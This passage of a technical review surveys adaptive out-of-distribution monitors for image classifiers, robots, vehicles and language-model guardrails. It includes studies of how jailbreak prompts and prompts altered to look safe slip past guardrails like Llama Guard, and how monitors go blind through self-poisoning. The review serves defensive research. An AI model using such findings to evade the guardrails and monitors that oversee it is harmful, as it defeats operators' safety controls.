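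Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give an example of how knowing the OOD inputs would help in setting a threshold. Each input has a score, and a higher score means a more unusual input. ID scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1.96, set from the ID data, misses nearly half of the OOD inputs. Lowering it to 1.35 catches 90% of them and still accepts 91% of ID inputs.

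Without labels, a monitor has access only to the sum of the two curves. It can detect that more inputs than usual have extreme values, but it can only estimate which of them are OOD.

### AUTO: updating the network

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, proposed an early method that acts on such guesses. AUTO updates the classifier while it is in use:

1. Before deployment, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the top-class probability on ID data, and use them to set an upper and a lower cutoff.
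2. If a new input's top-class probability is above the upper cutoff, presume that it is ID. Store it in a memory that holds one image per class, replacing the previous image of that class.
3. If the probability is below the lower cutoff, presume that the input is OOD. Adjust the last block of the network so that it becomes less confident about this input.
4. During the same adjustment, train on the stored ID images and penalise the network if its predicted class differs from the original classifier's.
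5. Move the lower cutoff to the running average of the scores of presumed OOD inputs.

Inputs between the two cutoffs change nothing. Step 4 is meant to stop the network from forgetting its original task. When Yang and colleagues trained only on presumed OOD inputs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.5% to 65.9%, and the miss rate at 95% acceptance was still 60.3%. Adding the stored ID images restored the accuracy and cut the miss rate to 12.5%. The penalty for changed predictions lowered the miss rate further, to 11.9%.

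The original classifier's top-class probability missed 83.5%, and the best method that neither updated the network nor trained on outliers missed 71.3%. On ImageNet, AUTO reduced the average miss rate from 64.7% to 13.5%, but accuracy on the known classes fell from 76.1% to 73.4%.

In the CIFAR tests, half of the inputs were OOD. The gains were much smaller when OOD inputs were less common:

| OOD images, with CIFAR-100 as ID | Miss rate without updates | With updates, 10% of inputs OOD | With updates, 50% of inputs OOD |
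|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 78.6% | 44.9% | 19.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 81.5% | 77.8% | 47.5% |

When 10% of inputs were OOD, AUTO barely improved on the original classifier for scenes. It would have even less to learn from in a hospital where 1% of scans are OOD. But on textures, the miss rate rose again when 90% of inputs were OOD. Yang and colleagues explain that OOD images can get into the ID memory.

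### AdaODD: storing examples instead

AdaODD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged. It starts with the stored features of the ID training data and gives each example a weight of 1. A new input's score is

score = −(average of distance × weight over the k nearest stored examples)

AdaODD flags an input if its score is below the threshold. It also stores inputs that it classifies as clearly OOD or clearly ID, and gives the presumed OOD ones a larger weight, such as 5 or 10.

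Without the larger weight, a stored OOD example would make nearby inputs look ID. Suppose a scan has features (2, 2), the nearest ID example is at (1, 1), k is 1 and the threshold is −1. The distance is 1.41, so the score is −1.41 and AdaODD flags the scan. If AdaODD then stores an OOD example at (2.5, 2.5), which is 0.71 away, a weight of 1 raises the score to −0.71 and AdaODD no longer flags the scan. With a weight of 5, the score falls to −3.54 and AdaODD still flags it.

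With ImageNet as the ID data, this reduced the average miss rate from 54.0% to 16.0%. But in the main experiments, the researchers set the threshold on ID images and then streamed only OOD images, so every image AdaODD flagged really was OOD. Afterwards, the adapted detector accepted 93.1% of the ID images, down from 95%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test that mixed ID and OOD images, the miss rates hardly changed.

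The ImageNet result depended on storing every flagged image. Storing only images whose scores were at least 10% beyond the threshold raised the miss rate from 16.0% to 30.2%. In a real stream, storing every flagged input would be risky. If 1% of 10,000 scans are OOD and the monitor flags 5% of the ordinary ones, it would store 495 ordinary scans and at most 100 OOD scans, so at least 83% of its stored "OOD" examples would be wrong.

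Zhang and colleagues also measured how much correct labels matter for another score, which compares an input's distance from OOD examples with its distance from ID examples. When they supplied true OOD examples amounting to 10% of the test set, the score missed 0.9% of OOD inputs. When it relied on its own low-confidence guesses instead, it missed 99.8%, and its AUROC was 1.8%, so it almost always ranked OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of stored OOD examples at the start and to wrong guesses later. AdaODD is less prone to this failure because it starts with a large set of correct ID examples.

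### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The dictionary in *OODD* stores presumed OOD inputs separately from the ID examples. An input's score is its similarity to nearby ID examples minus its similarity to nearby entries in the dictionary. The dictionary holds a fixed number of entries, between 128 and 2,048 in the main experiments. Once it is full, a new input replaces the highest-scoring entry only if the new input's initial score is lower. Before any OOD inputs arrive, the dictionary contains crops of ID training images on which the classifier has low confidence.

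With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the method raised AUROC on far-OOD images to 93.6%, from 82.4% with plain nearest-neighbour distance. On near-OOD images, AUROC rose only from 80.2% to 82.1%, and the miss rate was still 57.0%. The method therefore helps least with OOD inputs like the stroke scan.

The order of arrival affected the miss rate in a test where OOD images of textures, scenes and house numbers came one collection after another. The dictionary cut the average miss rate from 55.3% to between 35.9% and 37.9%, depending on the order. The miss rate for house numbers was 8.1% when they came first and 18.7% when they came last.

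*OODD* also reports that a very large dictionary collects ID inputs and makes OOD detection worse. This could easily happen when OOD inputs are rare. In one test with 10,000 ID images and 100 OOD images, performance settled after the first few batches, but those 100 OOD images could have filled at most 5% of a dictionary of the usual size, 2,048 entries.

The 2026 methods use models trained on images and text together to compare each image with descriptions of the known classes and "negative" descriptions of other things. They flag images that fit the negative descriptions better. Earlier methods fix the negative descriptions in advance. *TTL* (2026) learns them from the unlabelled stream and adds a step to remove noise caused by wrong guesses. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) learns a negative description from each presumed OOD image and keeps it dissimilar to the descriptions of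 ID classes, because hard ID images could otherwise contaminate it. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and four collections of OOD images, the paper reports that average FPR95 (under the usual convention, the share of OOD images missed) fell from 14.0% to 6.7%.

### How one wrong guess leads to another

A simple monitor shows why contamination can spread. Suppose it describes each scan by one number and accepts a scan that lies within 1.0 of any stored ID example. It then stores every scan it accepts. The original ID examples go up to 5.0, and three stroke scans arrive:

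| Stroke scan | Distance from the original ID examples | Distance from the nearest stored example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | accept and store |
| 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | accept and store |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | accept and store |

A fixed monitor would have missed only the first scan, but the updated one misses all three because each stored stroke makes the next one look familiar. Storing only scans within 0.5 of an example would prevent this, since the first stroke would pass but not be stored. That rule would still fail on a more gradual sequence, such as 5.4, 5.8 and 6.2.

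Conversely, a dictionary of presumed OOD inputs can fill with ID inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studied this in 96 combinations of datasets and models covering images, text and documents. The dictionaries took in a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contained no OOD inputs. This was most harmful when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts separated by long stretches of ID inputs.

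In bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were ID. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the same detector left unchanged, and by 11.4 points in a repeat with new random streams. Changing the share of each batch that entered the dictionary affected the size of the drop but didn't prevent it. A detector that added presumed ID inputs to its ID examples, as AdaODD does, lost only 2.6 points.

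Balachandran found that a straight line describes the feedback well:

share of new entries that are wrong ≈ 0.05 + 0.945 × share of existing entries that are wrong

With a clean dictionary, only 5% of additions would be mistakes. Those mistakes make other ordinary inputs look more like OOD ones, so more ordinary inputs are added. The share of mistakes levels off when it is the same among new entries as among existing ones, at 0.05 / (1 − 0.945), or about 91%. The slope of 0.945 is largely due to the rule of adding a fixed share of each batch. *OODD* replaces an entry only with a lower-scoring one, so its dictionary may behave differently.

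To break the loop, Balachandran compares each candidate with a frozen set of ID examples instead of the changing dictionary, and admits only candidates that would be very unusual among those examples. Wrong entries then stayed at or below 11.1% in the main experiments. But at the same false-alarm rate, the cleaner dictionary didn't detect more OOD inputs than the original score. The frozen examples also came from the same source as the ID test inputs, so a hospital would need a recent set of scans it knew were ordinary.

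### Detecting that the inputs have changed

A system can detect a change in a stream's scores without guessing which individual inputs are OOD. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures how different two sets of numbers are. Suppose 5% of a hospital's reference scans scored below 2.36, but 30% of the latest 100 scans do. The gap at that score is 25 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap at any score, and the system raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit.

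*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied this test to four guardrails, classifiers that screen language model inputs or outputs for harmful content. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm limit using the largest gap in each of 50 streams without a change.

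A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change caused no alarm. Of 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. All 800 changed streams eventually caused an alarm, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or in the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came 39.7 inputs after the change on average. The delay ranged from about 24 inputs for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for another on prompts in a mixture of languages.

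The study measured a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a guardrail that classified them all correctly would set off the alarm. A monitor can also miss a loss of accuracy. In a small test with 22 prompts that attack methods had altered to look safe to one guardrail, that guardrail's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

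When Leong added harmless coding questions, creative writing and longer conversations to one guardrail's traffic, the share of unchanged streams that set off a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit on representative traffic lowered that share to 2.6%. A hospital would likewise need to set its limit on scans from all its departments and scanners.

The KS test also detects rare diseases poorly. In a simulation, it detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of inputs were of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected the change when 4% of inputs were new, but took about 930 inputs to do so. Leong's evidence on CUSUM's false alarms in mixed traffic is contradictory, with a rate near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

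### Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust its confidence using conformal prediction. This method gives each input a set of possible labels that should include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Take examples with known labels and measure how poorly the classifier's output fits each correct label.
2. Find the cutoff that 90% of these examples meet.
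3. For a new input, keep every label that meets the cutoff.
4. Use the answer if exactly one label remains. Otherwise abstain, for example by asking a person.

The 90% guarantee holds if new inputs are like the examples from step 1. If the inputs change, the system can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. It estimates the weights by training a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An old example that is five times as likely to appear among the new inputs as among the old ones should count five times.

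This reweighting failed for three of the four guardrails. With only a few hundred inputs and hundreds or thousands of features per input, the small classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every old example therefore looked completely unlike the new inputs and received the minimum weight. Because the weights were all equal, the cutoff stayed almost the same, and the output did not show that the reweighting had failed.

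On the jailbreak prompts, compressing the features to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong didn't measure this recovery on other kinds of change, or how often the system abstained. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the figures also reflect a change in the labels.

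*WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and adjustment in one method. It aims to adapt to mild changes, raise an alarm quickly when a change is harmful, and look for the cause. Much like the betting test of Xu and colleagues, it accumulates evidence against an assumption about the data. A standard conformal test of this kind assumes that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so even a harmless change can set it off. *WATCH* uses a weighted version that can allow for an expected kind of change.

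WATCH builds on tests that remain valid however long they run, whereas Leong's KS limit comes from simulated streams of limited length, so the chance that Leong's monitor raises at least one false alarm keeps growing with time. But weighted methods like WATCH depend on good weights, and Leong's results show that estimated weights can fail without warning. Leong didn't test WATCH on the guardrails, so it isn't clear whether WATCH would have the same problem.

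### New scanner or new disease?

An alarm can mean that ordinary inputs have changed or that OOD inputs have arrived, and sometimes the scores fit both explanations equally well. Suppose a hospital's threshold flags 10% of ordinary scans. One week it flags 145 of 1,000 scans instead of the expected 100. There are two possible causes:

- A new scanner gives more ordinary scans low scores. All 145 flagged scans are ordinary.
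- The scanner hasn't changed, but 50 stroke patients have arrived. The monitor flags 95 of the 950 ordinary scans and all 50 strokes.

If the stroke scans have the same spread of scores as the ordinary scans that the monitor usually flags, the scores look the same in both cases. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, the hospital has to lower its threshold until it flags only 100 of the 145 scans. In the second case, the same threshold would catch only about 100/145, or 69%, of the strokes. Balachandran proves that this holds for any method without labels. If it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α when ordinary inputs change, the share of such OOD inputs it can catch is at most

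α / (π + α(1 − π))

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD. With α = 10%, the miss rate in this worst case is at least 8% when 1% of inputs are OOD, 31% when 5% are, and 47% when 10% are. OOD inputs that score much lower than ordinary ones are easier to separate.

Without labels, a monitor can still control false alarms if it is allowed to miss more OOD inputs. Balachandran's recalibration method estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs, then flags few enough inputs to keep the false-alarm rate within its target even if every flagged input is in-distribution (ID). For example, if at most 20% of inputs are OOD and the target is 10%, it flags 8% of the stream, less a margin for chance. At least 80% of inputs are ID, so the false-alarm rate is at most 8/80, or 10%. In tests where an old threshold gave too many false alarms, the new one kept the rate below 10% every time, with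 an average of 4.2%. It caught a median of 67% of the OOD inputs that a threshold set on current ID data would have caught. The estimated upper limit rests on an assumption that nobody can check without labels, but the hospital can instead choose a cautious limit as a matter of policy.

A few labels can establish whether strokes or the scanner caused the alarm, which the scores can't. If strokes caused it, 50 of the 145 flagged scans are strokes, and a doctor who reads ten of the flagged scans at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one stroke. If all ten are ordinary, the scanner is the more likely cause.

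The hospital still has to check a random sample of accepted scans to measure the miss rate, but it can check more of them after an alarm, for example 20% instead of the usual 2%. It should check some even when there is no alarm, because a new disease that makes up 1% of scans may not set one off.

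## What happened when monitors were updated in robots, vehicles and language-model services?

Most of the experiments so far used image collections whose labels the researchers already knew. Other researchers have updated monitors on robot arms, in a driving simulator, in software for a small fleet of vehicles, and in a commercial service that screens language-model traffic. The labels in these systems usually come from events such as a person taking over the controls, rather than from a reviewer who says whether each input is ID or OOD. Several of the systems monitor for failures as well as unfamiliar inputs.

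### Robot arms: a takeover as a label

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for a robot arm that learns tasks by imitating people. A person can take over by remote control when the arm is about to fail. Whatever the robot was doing just before a takeover is labeled a failure, because the person evidently thought it risky. The monitor can therefore learn about failures without the robot having to break anything.

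The loop runs in rounds:

1. People demonstrate the task, and the robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, learns to copy them.
2. In round 1, a person watches the whole time and takes over when necessary.
3. The system trains the monitor and retrains the policy on the recordings.
4. In round 2, the robot works alone until the monitor raises an alarm. A person then watches and takes over if necessary.
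5. The system retrains the policy and the monitor on all recordings so far, and round 3 begins.

The monitor uses a learned model of how the scene changes to generate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and runs two checks on them. The OOD check raises an alarm if the predicted states are, on average, more than 0.06 from the nearest state in the expert demonstrations. If the OOD check raises no alarm, a failure classifier estimates how likely the predicted states are to lead to a failure. It raises an alarm only if 5 of the last 10 states looked like failures, so that a single odd state doesn't cause an interruption.

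Only the failure classifier learns from the takeovers. The OOD check keeps the expert demonstrations as its reference data and 0.06 as its threshold. But its features come from a network that the system retrains every round, so the distances can change, and the same threshold may be stricter in one round than in the next.

The table shows how often the robot and the person together completed the task. Round 1 has no figures because a person watched throughout.

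| Task | Setting | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best alternative in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | Simulated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading | Simulated | 93.2% | 98.7% | 80.0% |
| Coffee pod packing | Physical | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | Physical | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of takeovers similar across methods, so extra human help doesn't explain the lead over the alternatives. The rise between rounds is harder to interpret, because the policy and the monitor learned from the same recordings. The 9-point improvement in coffee pod packing may have come from better packing by the robot, better-timed alarms, or both.

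A separate test evaluated the monitor alone. A person watched the robot continuously, and the researchers compared the person's takeovers with the periods when the monitor would have raised an alarm. They measured agreement by dividing the time covered by both by the time covered by either. The monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the task, while the best alternative scored between 0.08 and 0.20. If alarms and takeovers lasted equally long, a score of 0.3 would mean that a little less than half of the alarm time overlapped with takeovers, so the two still often failed to coincide. The test doesn't compare rounds, so it can't show whether retraining brought alarms and takeovers closer together.

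Takeovers are also imperfect labels. One person supervised each task, so the classifier learned that person's idea of risk, and a nervous supervisor might take over when the robot would have recovered. From round 2 on, people watched only after an alarm, so a failure that the monitor missed led to no takeover, and the labelling rule treated the moments before it as normal. Reviewing only flagged inputs causes the same problem in a hospital, but it is less severe here because a dropped gear is a visible failure, which lowers the success rate even if nobody labels it. In round 3, 17% of gear assemblies failed despite the monitor and the person.

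### A robot fleet with a moving threshold

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to many tasks at once. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, keeps the network that produces the features frozen, so distances are comparable across rounds. The OOD check groups states from all recordings so far into clusters and measures a new state's distance from the nearest cluster centre, so situations that the robot has already met come to count as familiar.

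The threshold depends on how much of the time the robot works without a person. If that share is a, the OOD check flags a state when its distance exceeds this percentile of the distances for familiar states:

percentile = 95.2 − 17.7 × exp(−3.2 × a)

For a robot that always needs a person (a = 0), the threshold is at about the 78th percentile and flags 22% of familiar states. It flags 8% at a = 0.5 and 5.5% at a = 1, so alarms become rarer as the robot improves. These figures take a as the robot's share of the time, which is how the paper plots the curve and matches the behaviour the researchers describe. The formula printed in the paper uses the human's share instead, which would make alarms more frequent as the robot improved.

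This rule controls how often the robots interrupt people, whereas the threshold of Vishwakarma and colleagues controls misses. The rule could also loosen its threshold when it should tighten it. After round 1, people take over only when the monitor has raised an alarm. If the monitor starts to miss failures, takeovers become rarer, the robot appears more independent, and the threshold loosens further. The experiments showed no sign of this, but they lasted only three rounds.

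Sirius-Fleet ran on 12 simulated tasks and 10 physical ones, with five human operators. The robot and the operators together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. The policy's success without human help also rose, by 13% in simulation and 45% on the physical robots, so the monitor's contribution is again hard to separate from the policy's.

Liu and colleagues also found that Sirius-Fleet did better than three other monitors on five simulated tasks. They blame the other monitors' fixed thresholds for needless takeovers on some tasks and poor results on others. But those monitors also use different scores, and the researchers did not test Sirius-Fleet itself with a fixed threshold. In another test, they measured how well alarms matched a person's takeovers on five tasks. The average match was 74% with the failure classifier and the OOD check together, 59% with the classifier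 alone and 47% with the OOD check alone. For turning off a tap, the OOD check alone reached only 11%. Many of the moments that worried people were therefore familiar to the robot.

Both robot studies used slow tasks in which a person has time to correct the robot's mistakes. Takeovers would be less useful as labels in a fast-moving vehicle, because the person may not react before a crash.

### Self-driving cars: good driving as a label

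*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* introduced the monitor SelfOracle in 2019. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and scores each camera image by how poorly the network reproduces it. The monitor doesn't change after deployment. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) found that monitors of this kind raise many false alarms even in ordinary conditions, mainly because some ordinary scenes are rare in the training data.

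Their remedy needs no human labels. A car collects large numbers of camera images on the road, but without the correct steering angles these can't train the driving network. They can train an autoencoder, which only has to reproduce the image. The remaining problem is which images to add, since adding a truly dangerous scene would teach the monitor to ignore it. Stocco and Tonella use the car's own driving to decide:

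1. The monitor flags an image if its rebuilding error is above the threshold.
2. The system checks whether the car is driving well at that moment.
3. If it is, the alarm was probably false, and the image goes into the data for retraining.
4. If it isn't, the image goes into a separate store for later study.
5. The system retrains the autoencoder, sets a new threshold and replaces the old monitor.

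They tried two measures of good driving. The first is the driving network's uncertainty, estimated by running it 128 times on the same image with different parts switched off at random. Uncertainty is high if the steering angles vary a lot. The second is the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the third.

This kind of label records whether the system can cope with an input, which is close to what Guérin and colleagues wanted monitors to predict. The label can still be wrong, because a car may be in the middle of its lane a few seconds before it leaves the road. If the car repeatedly breaks safety rules, Stocco and Tonella would take it out of service and retrain the driving network offline.

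They compared two ways to retrain. Rebalancing copies the false alarms and discards some of the ordinary images. For example, with 26 false alarms and 2,314 ordinary images, using each false alarm twice and keeping half of the ordinary images gives 52 + 1,157 = 1,209 images. Weighted retraining uses every image once but gives more weight to those the autoencoder rebuilds poorly.

Stocco and Tonella tested eight versions of the autoencoder on three simulated tracks in sunny weather. Before retraining, one large version raised an average of 149 likely false alarms per track. When good driving was measured by distance from the centre, rebalancing cut this to 9 and weighted retraining cut it to 3. A much smaller version improved less, from 156 to 67 with rebalancing and 60 with weighted retraining. Weighted retraining also changed the monitor's errors on familiar images less than rebalancing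 did.

Fewer false alarms are useful only if the monitor still predicts failures. The researchers tested failure prediction in increasingly heavy rain, which was not in the car's training data. The table gives results three seconds before a failure for the small autoencoder with weighted retraining.

| Track | Failures missed, before retraining | After | Alarms that were correct, before | After |
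|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0% | 0% | 60% | 82% |
| Jungle | 64% | 72% | 56% | 100% |
| Mountain | 39% | 26% | 64% | 74% |

Averaged over the three tracks, the share of missed failures barely changed (34% before retraining, 33% after). On the Jungle track, however, the monitor stopped raising false alarms but missed more failures. Stocco and Tonella conclude that retraining lowers false alarms without reducing the ability to predict failures, but for this version that is true only on average, not on every track. The monitor may have missed more failures on Jungle because the retraining data contain only corrections for false alarms, so nothing in them makes the monitor stricter.

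The driving network stayed the same throughout, so the changes in false alarms and missed failures come from the monitor. The study provides less evidence about adapting to a changing world, because the images used for retraining came from the same sunny conditions as the original training data. The update therefore mostly repaired gaps in that data. The tracks also had no other traffic.

### Connected vehicles: mixing new and old data

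A monitor can also become outdated when engineers change the system it watches. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues studied this in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), using a test fleet of four unmanned vehicles that park themselves. Their monitor checks the processor and memory use of seven programs on the server that coordinates the vehicles for signs of a fault.

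The monitor chooses among seven existing anomaly detectors for each program, because a detector that works well on steady data may fail on erratic data. It learns which detector to choose by trial and error, with rewards of +40 for a correct alarm, −15 for a false alarm, −20 for a missed anomaly and +0.1 for correctly raising no alarm.

Updating works as follows:

1. Three statistical tests compare recent data with older data. The system alerts the operator only if all three find a change.
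2. The operator looks at the monitor's alarms and confirms or corrects them.
3. The operator decides when to retrain.
4. Each batch of training data contains 60% new examples and 40% old ones.

The old examples are there to limit forgetting, as in active monitoring. Weiß and colleagues then installed a real software update on the server. Processor use became much more erratic, and about ten minutes later all three tests indicated that the data had changed.

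The F1 score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of anomalies detected, as 2PR/(P + R). Before the software update, the monitor had a precision of 71% and a recall of 68%, so it missed 32% of the anomalies and had an F1 of 0.69. The best single detector, used for every program, had an F1 of 0.11.

| | F1 on data from before the software update | F1 on data from after it |
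|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| After retraining | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Retraining recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost on the new data, mostly in the first 4,000 to 5,000 of 10,000 training steps. Performance on the old data didn't fall. The retraining curve for the old data starts at 0.64 rather than 0.69, so the two measurements may have used different samples.

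Weiß and colleagues didn't retrain the monitor on new data alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the monitor would have forgotten without the 40% of old examples. They chose the 60/40 split by trial and list a proper comparison of replay ratios as future work.

The result also depends on ideal labels. No operator took part in the retraining test, because the researchers had injected the anomalies themselves and entered the known answers through the operator's interface. Real operators would make mistakes, disagree and leave many alarms unread, and the system counts every alarm as false unless the operator confirms it. Weiß and colleagues chose this default to limit needless alarms and to learn only from confirmed ones. But if 70 of 100 alarms are real and a busy operator confirms only 30 of those, the system would train on the other 40 real anomalies as false alarms. A hospital that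 used the same default would train its monitor to accept every OOD scan whose biopsy result was late.

The operator usually comments on only one or two of the seven programs. For the rest, the system assumes its own decisions were right. Much of its training signal is therefore its own guesses, like the pseudo-labels in test-time adaptation. The study covers one application and one software update, so it doesn't show what happens after a long series of updates.

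### AdaptiveGuard: treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks

Attackers keep finding new ways around the guardrails of language-model services. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant uses a language model. In their first test, the guardrail LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% to 50% of similar prompts disguised with one of three jailbreak methods.

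AdaptiveGuard is a small guardrail that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. It also measures how far the prompt's features are from the centres of the safe and unsafe training prompts. If the distance to the nearer centre is greater than for 99% of the training prompts, it flags the prompt as OOD. Each flag leads to an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The method treats every flagged prompt as an attack, and no person checks the flag.

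In a test with 1,050 attack prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the OOD check missed 4.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The system had trained on about 17,000 other attack prompts as examples of OOD inputs, so it had some preparation for the ten types in the test.

Yang and colleagues then simulated the arrival of each attack type. They updated the guardrail on one prompt at a time and measured how many of 50 other prompts of the same type the guardrail blocked. AdaptiveGuard reached its best result after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard needed a median of 4 with the same updating procedure. Versions without updates stayed at their original level, which shows that the updates caused the improvement.

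The updates reduced performance on ordinary prompts only slightly. The median F1 on these prompts varied by at most 0.4 points during updating and was 85% after the last update. Retraining the whole network instead of the small set of added weights gave 80%.

In a further test, the researchers updated one guardrail on all ten attack types in sequence. It blocked every test prompt of each type. When they instead stopped updating once the guardrail blocked 95% of the current attack's prompts, it blocked 98% on average. They take this as evidence that the guardrail keeps its ability to block earlier attacks. However, they tested each type after its own round of updates, not after all ten rounds, so the test could not show whether later updates had made an earlier attack effective again.

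Updating was easier in the experiments than it would be in service, because the updates used only attack prompts that the OOD check had correctly flagged. In real traffic, false alarms would also cause updates. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag about 96 attacks and 340 ordinary prompts. More than three-quarters of its updates would then come from prompts that weren't attacks, and it would learn the wrong label for any of those that were harmless.

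The tests also contained no harmless prompts written in the same unusual forms as the attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything in those forms would get a perfect score. Blocking harmless prompts would be a serious mistake for a service whose customers sometimes write in unexpected ways, and neither the attack tests nor the ordinary prompts would reveal it.

### SESG: updates to a commercial guardrail

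*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system that has updated a guardrail in commercial use since April 2026. The guardrail belongs to Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. Two of the authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there.

SESG looks for new styles of attack, which put a familiar kind of harmful request into an unfamiliar form, and for new categories of harm that the guardrail never learned, such as help with gambling. Sangfor's security team collects the new attack styles from customers, its own tests, research papers and security forums. Customers report most of the new harm categories, but SESG also searches live traffic for them.

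The search uses a novelty score. SESG turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the 10 most similar conversations in the training data:

novelty = the average of (1 − similarity) over those 10 conversations

If the similarities average 0.6, for example, the novelty score is 0.4, and a higher score means a more unusual conversation. SESG scores each training conversation against the rest, then keeps any new conversation that scores higher than 99% of them. It groups these by similarity and alerts the security team once a group reaches 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers write about, or noise. SESG recalculates the threshold after every update so that a category it has learned no longer looks new.

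Under the 30-member rule, the team doesn't have to read isolated oddities, but it takes a long time to see rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 belongs to a new category, it takes about 300,000 conversations to collect 30 of them, and longer if some fall below the threshold or join another group. If even one successful attempt at a kind of harm would be serious, customers or the company's own tests would have to find it first.

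After the team confirms a threat, SESG does most of the remaining work:

1. Several large language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones share the form or topic of the harmful ones, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking the whole form or topic.
2. Other checks remove badly formed or wrongly labelled examples.
3. The current guardrail judges each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that it gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the examples.
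4. SESG trains a new guardrail from the original base model on the examples kept in this and all earlier rounds.
5. It puts the new guardrail into service if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and the score on no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points. Below 90, it writes new examples. In between, or after a larger drop on an earlier threat, it runs a further stage of training on all the data. After two failures, people take over.

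Step 4 is a more thorough form of replay than the 60/40 mix in the vehicle study, because it trains each new guardrail on every earlier threat. Since each guardrail starts from the base model, a bad update does not carry over to the next one.

An update takes about 16 hours: 2 hours of human work, 5 to write the examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. The extra training stage adds 8 hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG closed 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly.

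Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. The scores are F1, with harmful content as the positive class. The last column shows AdaptiveGuard, which they ran for comparison.

| Threat | Guardrail before any update | After the update for this threat | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack style A | 73 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| False territorial claims | 22 | 99 | 99 | 19 |
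| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 | 99 | 70 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 | 98 | 86 |
| Attack style B | 84 | 98 | 98 | 94 |
| Attack style C | 58 | 97 | 97 | 93 |

The original guardrail let through 57% of the conversations that sought help with gambling and blocked 18% of the harmless ones on the subject. The update cut these figures to 1% and 1.5%. For attack style B, the original guardrail already blocked nearly all the harmful conversations, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones in the same style. The update cut that to 2%, so nearly all of the benefit went to ordinary users. The average score over six public tests of general screening ability rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8.

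The tests mostly used real customer traffic that was held out of training. The updated guardrail also did well on three attack collections based on other researchers' methods, so its performance wasn't specific to Sangfor's customers. But all the figures come from test sets that the developers built after they knew about each threat, and the study doesn't estimate how much harmful content still gets through in live use. The "14 of 15" figure covers only threats that somebody had already noticed, so it measures how well SESG repairs known weaknesses and not how well it finds new ones.

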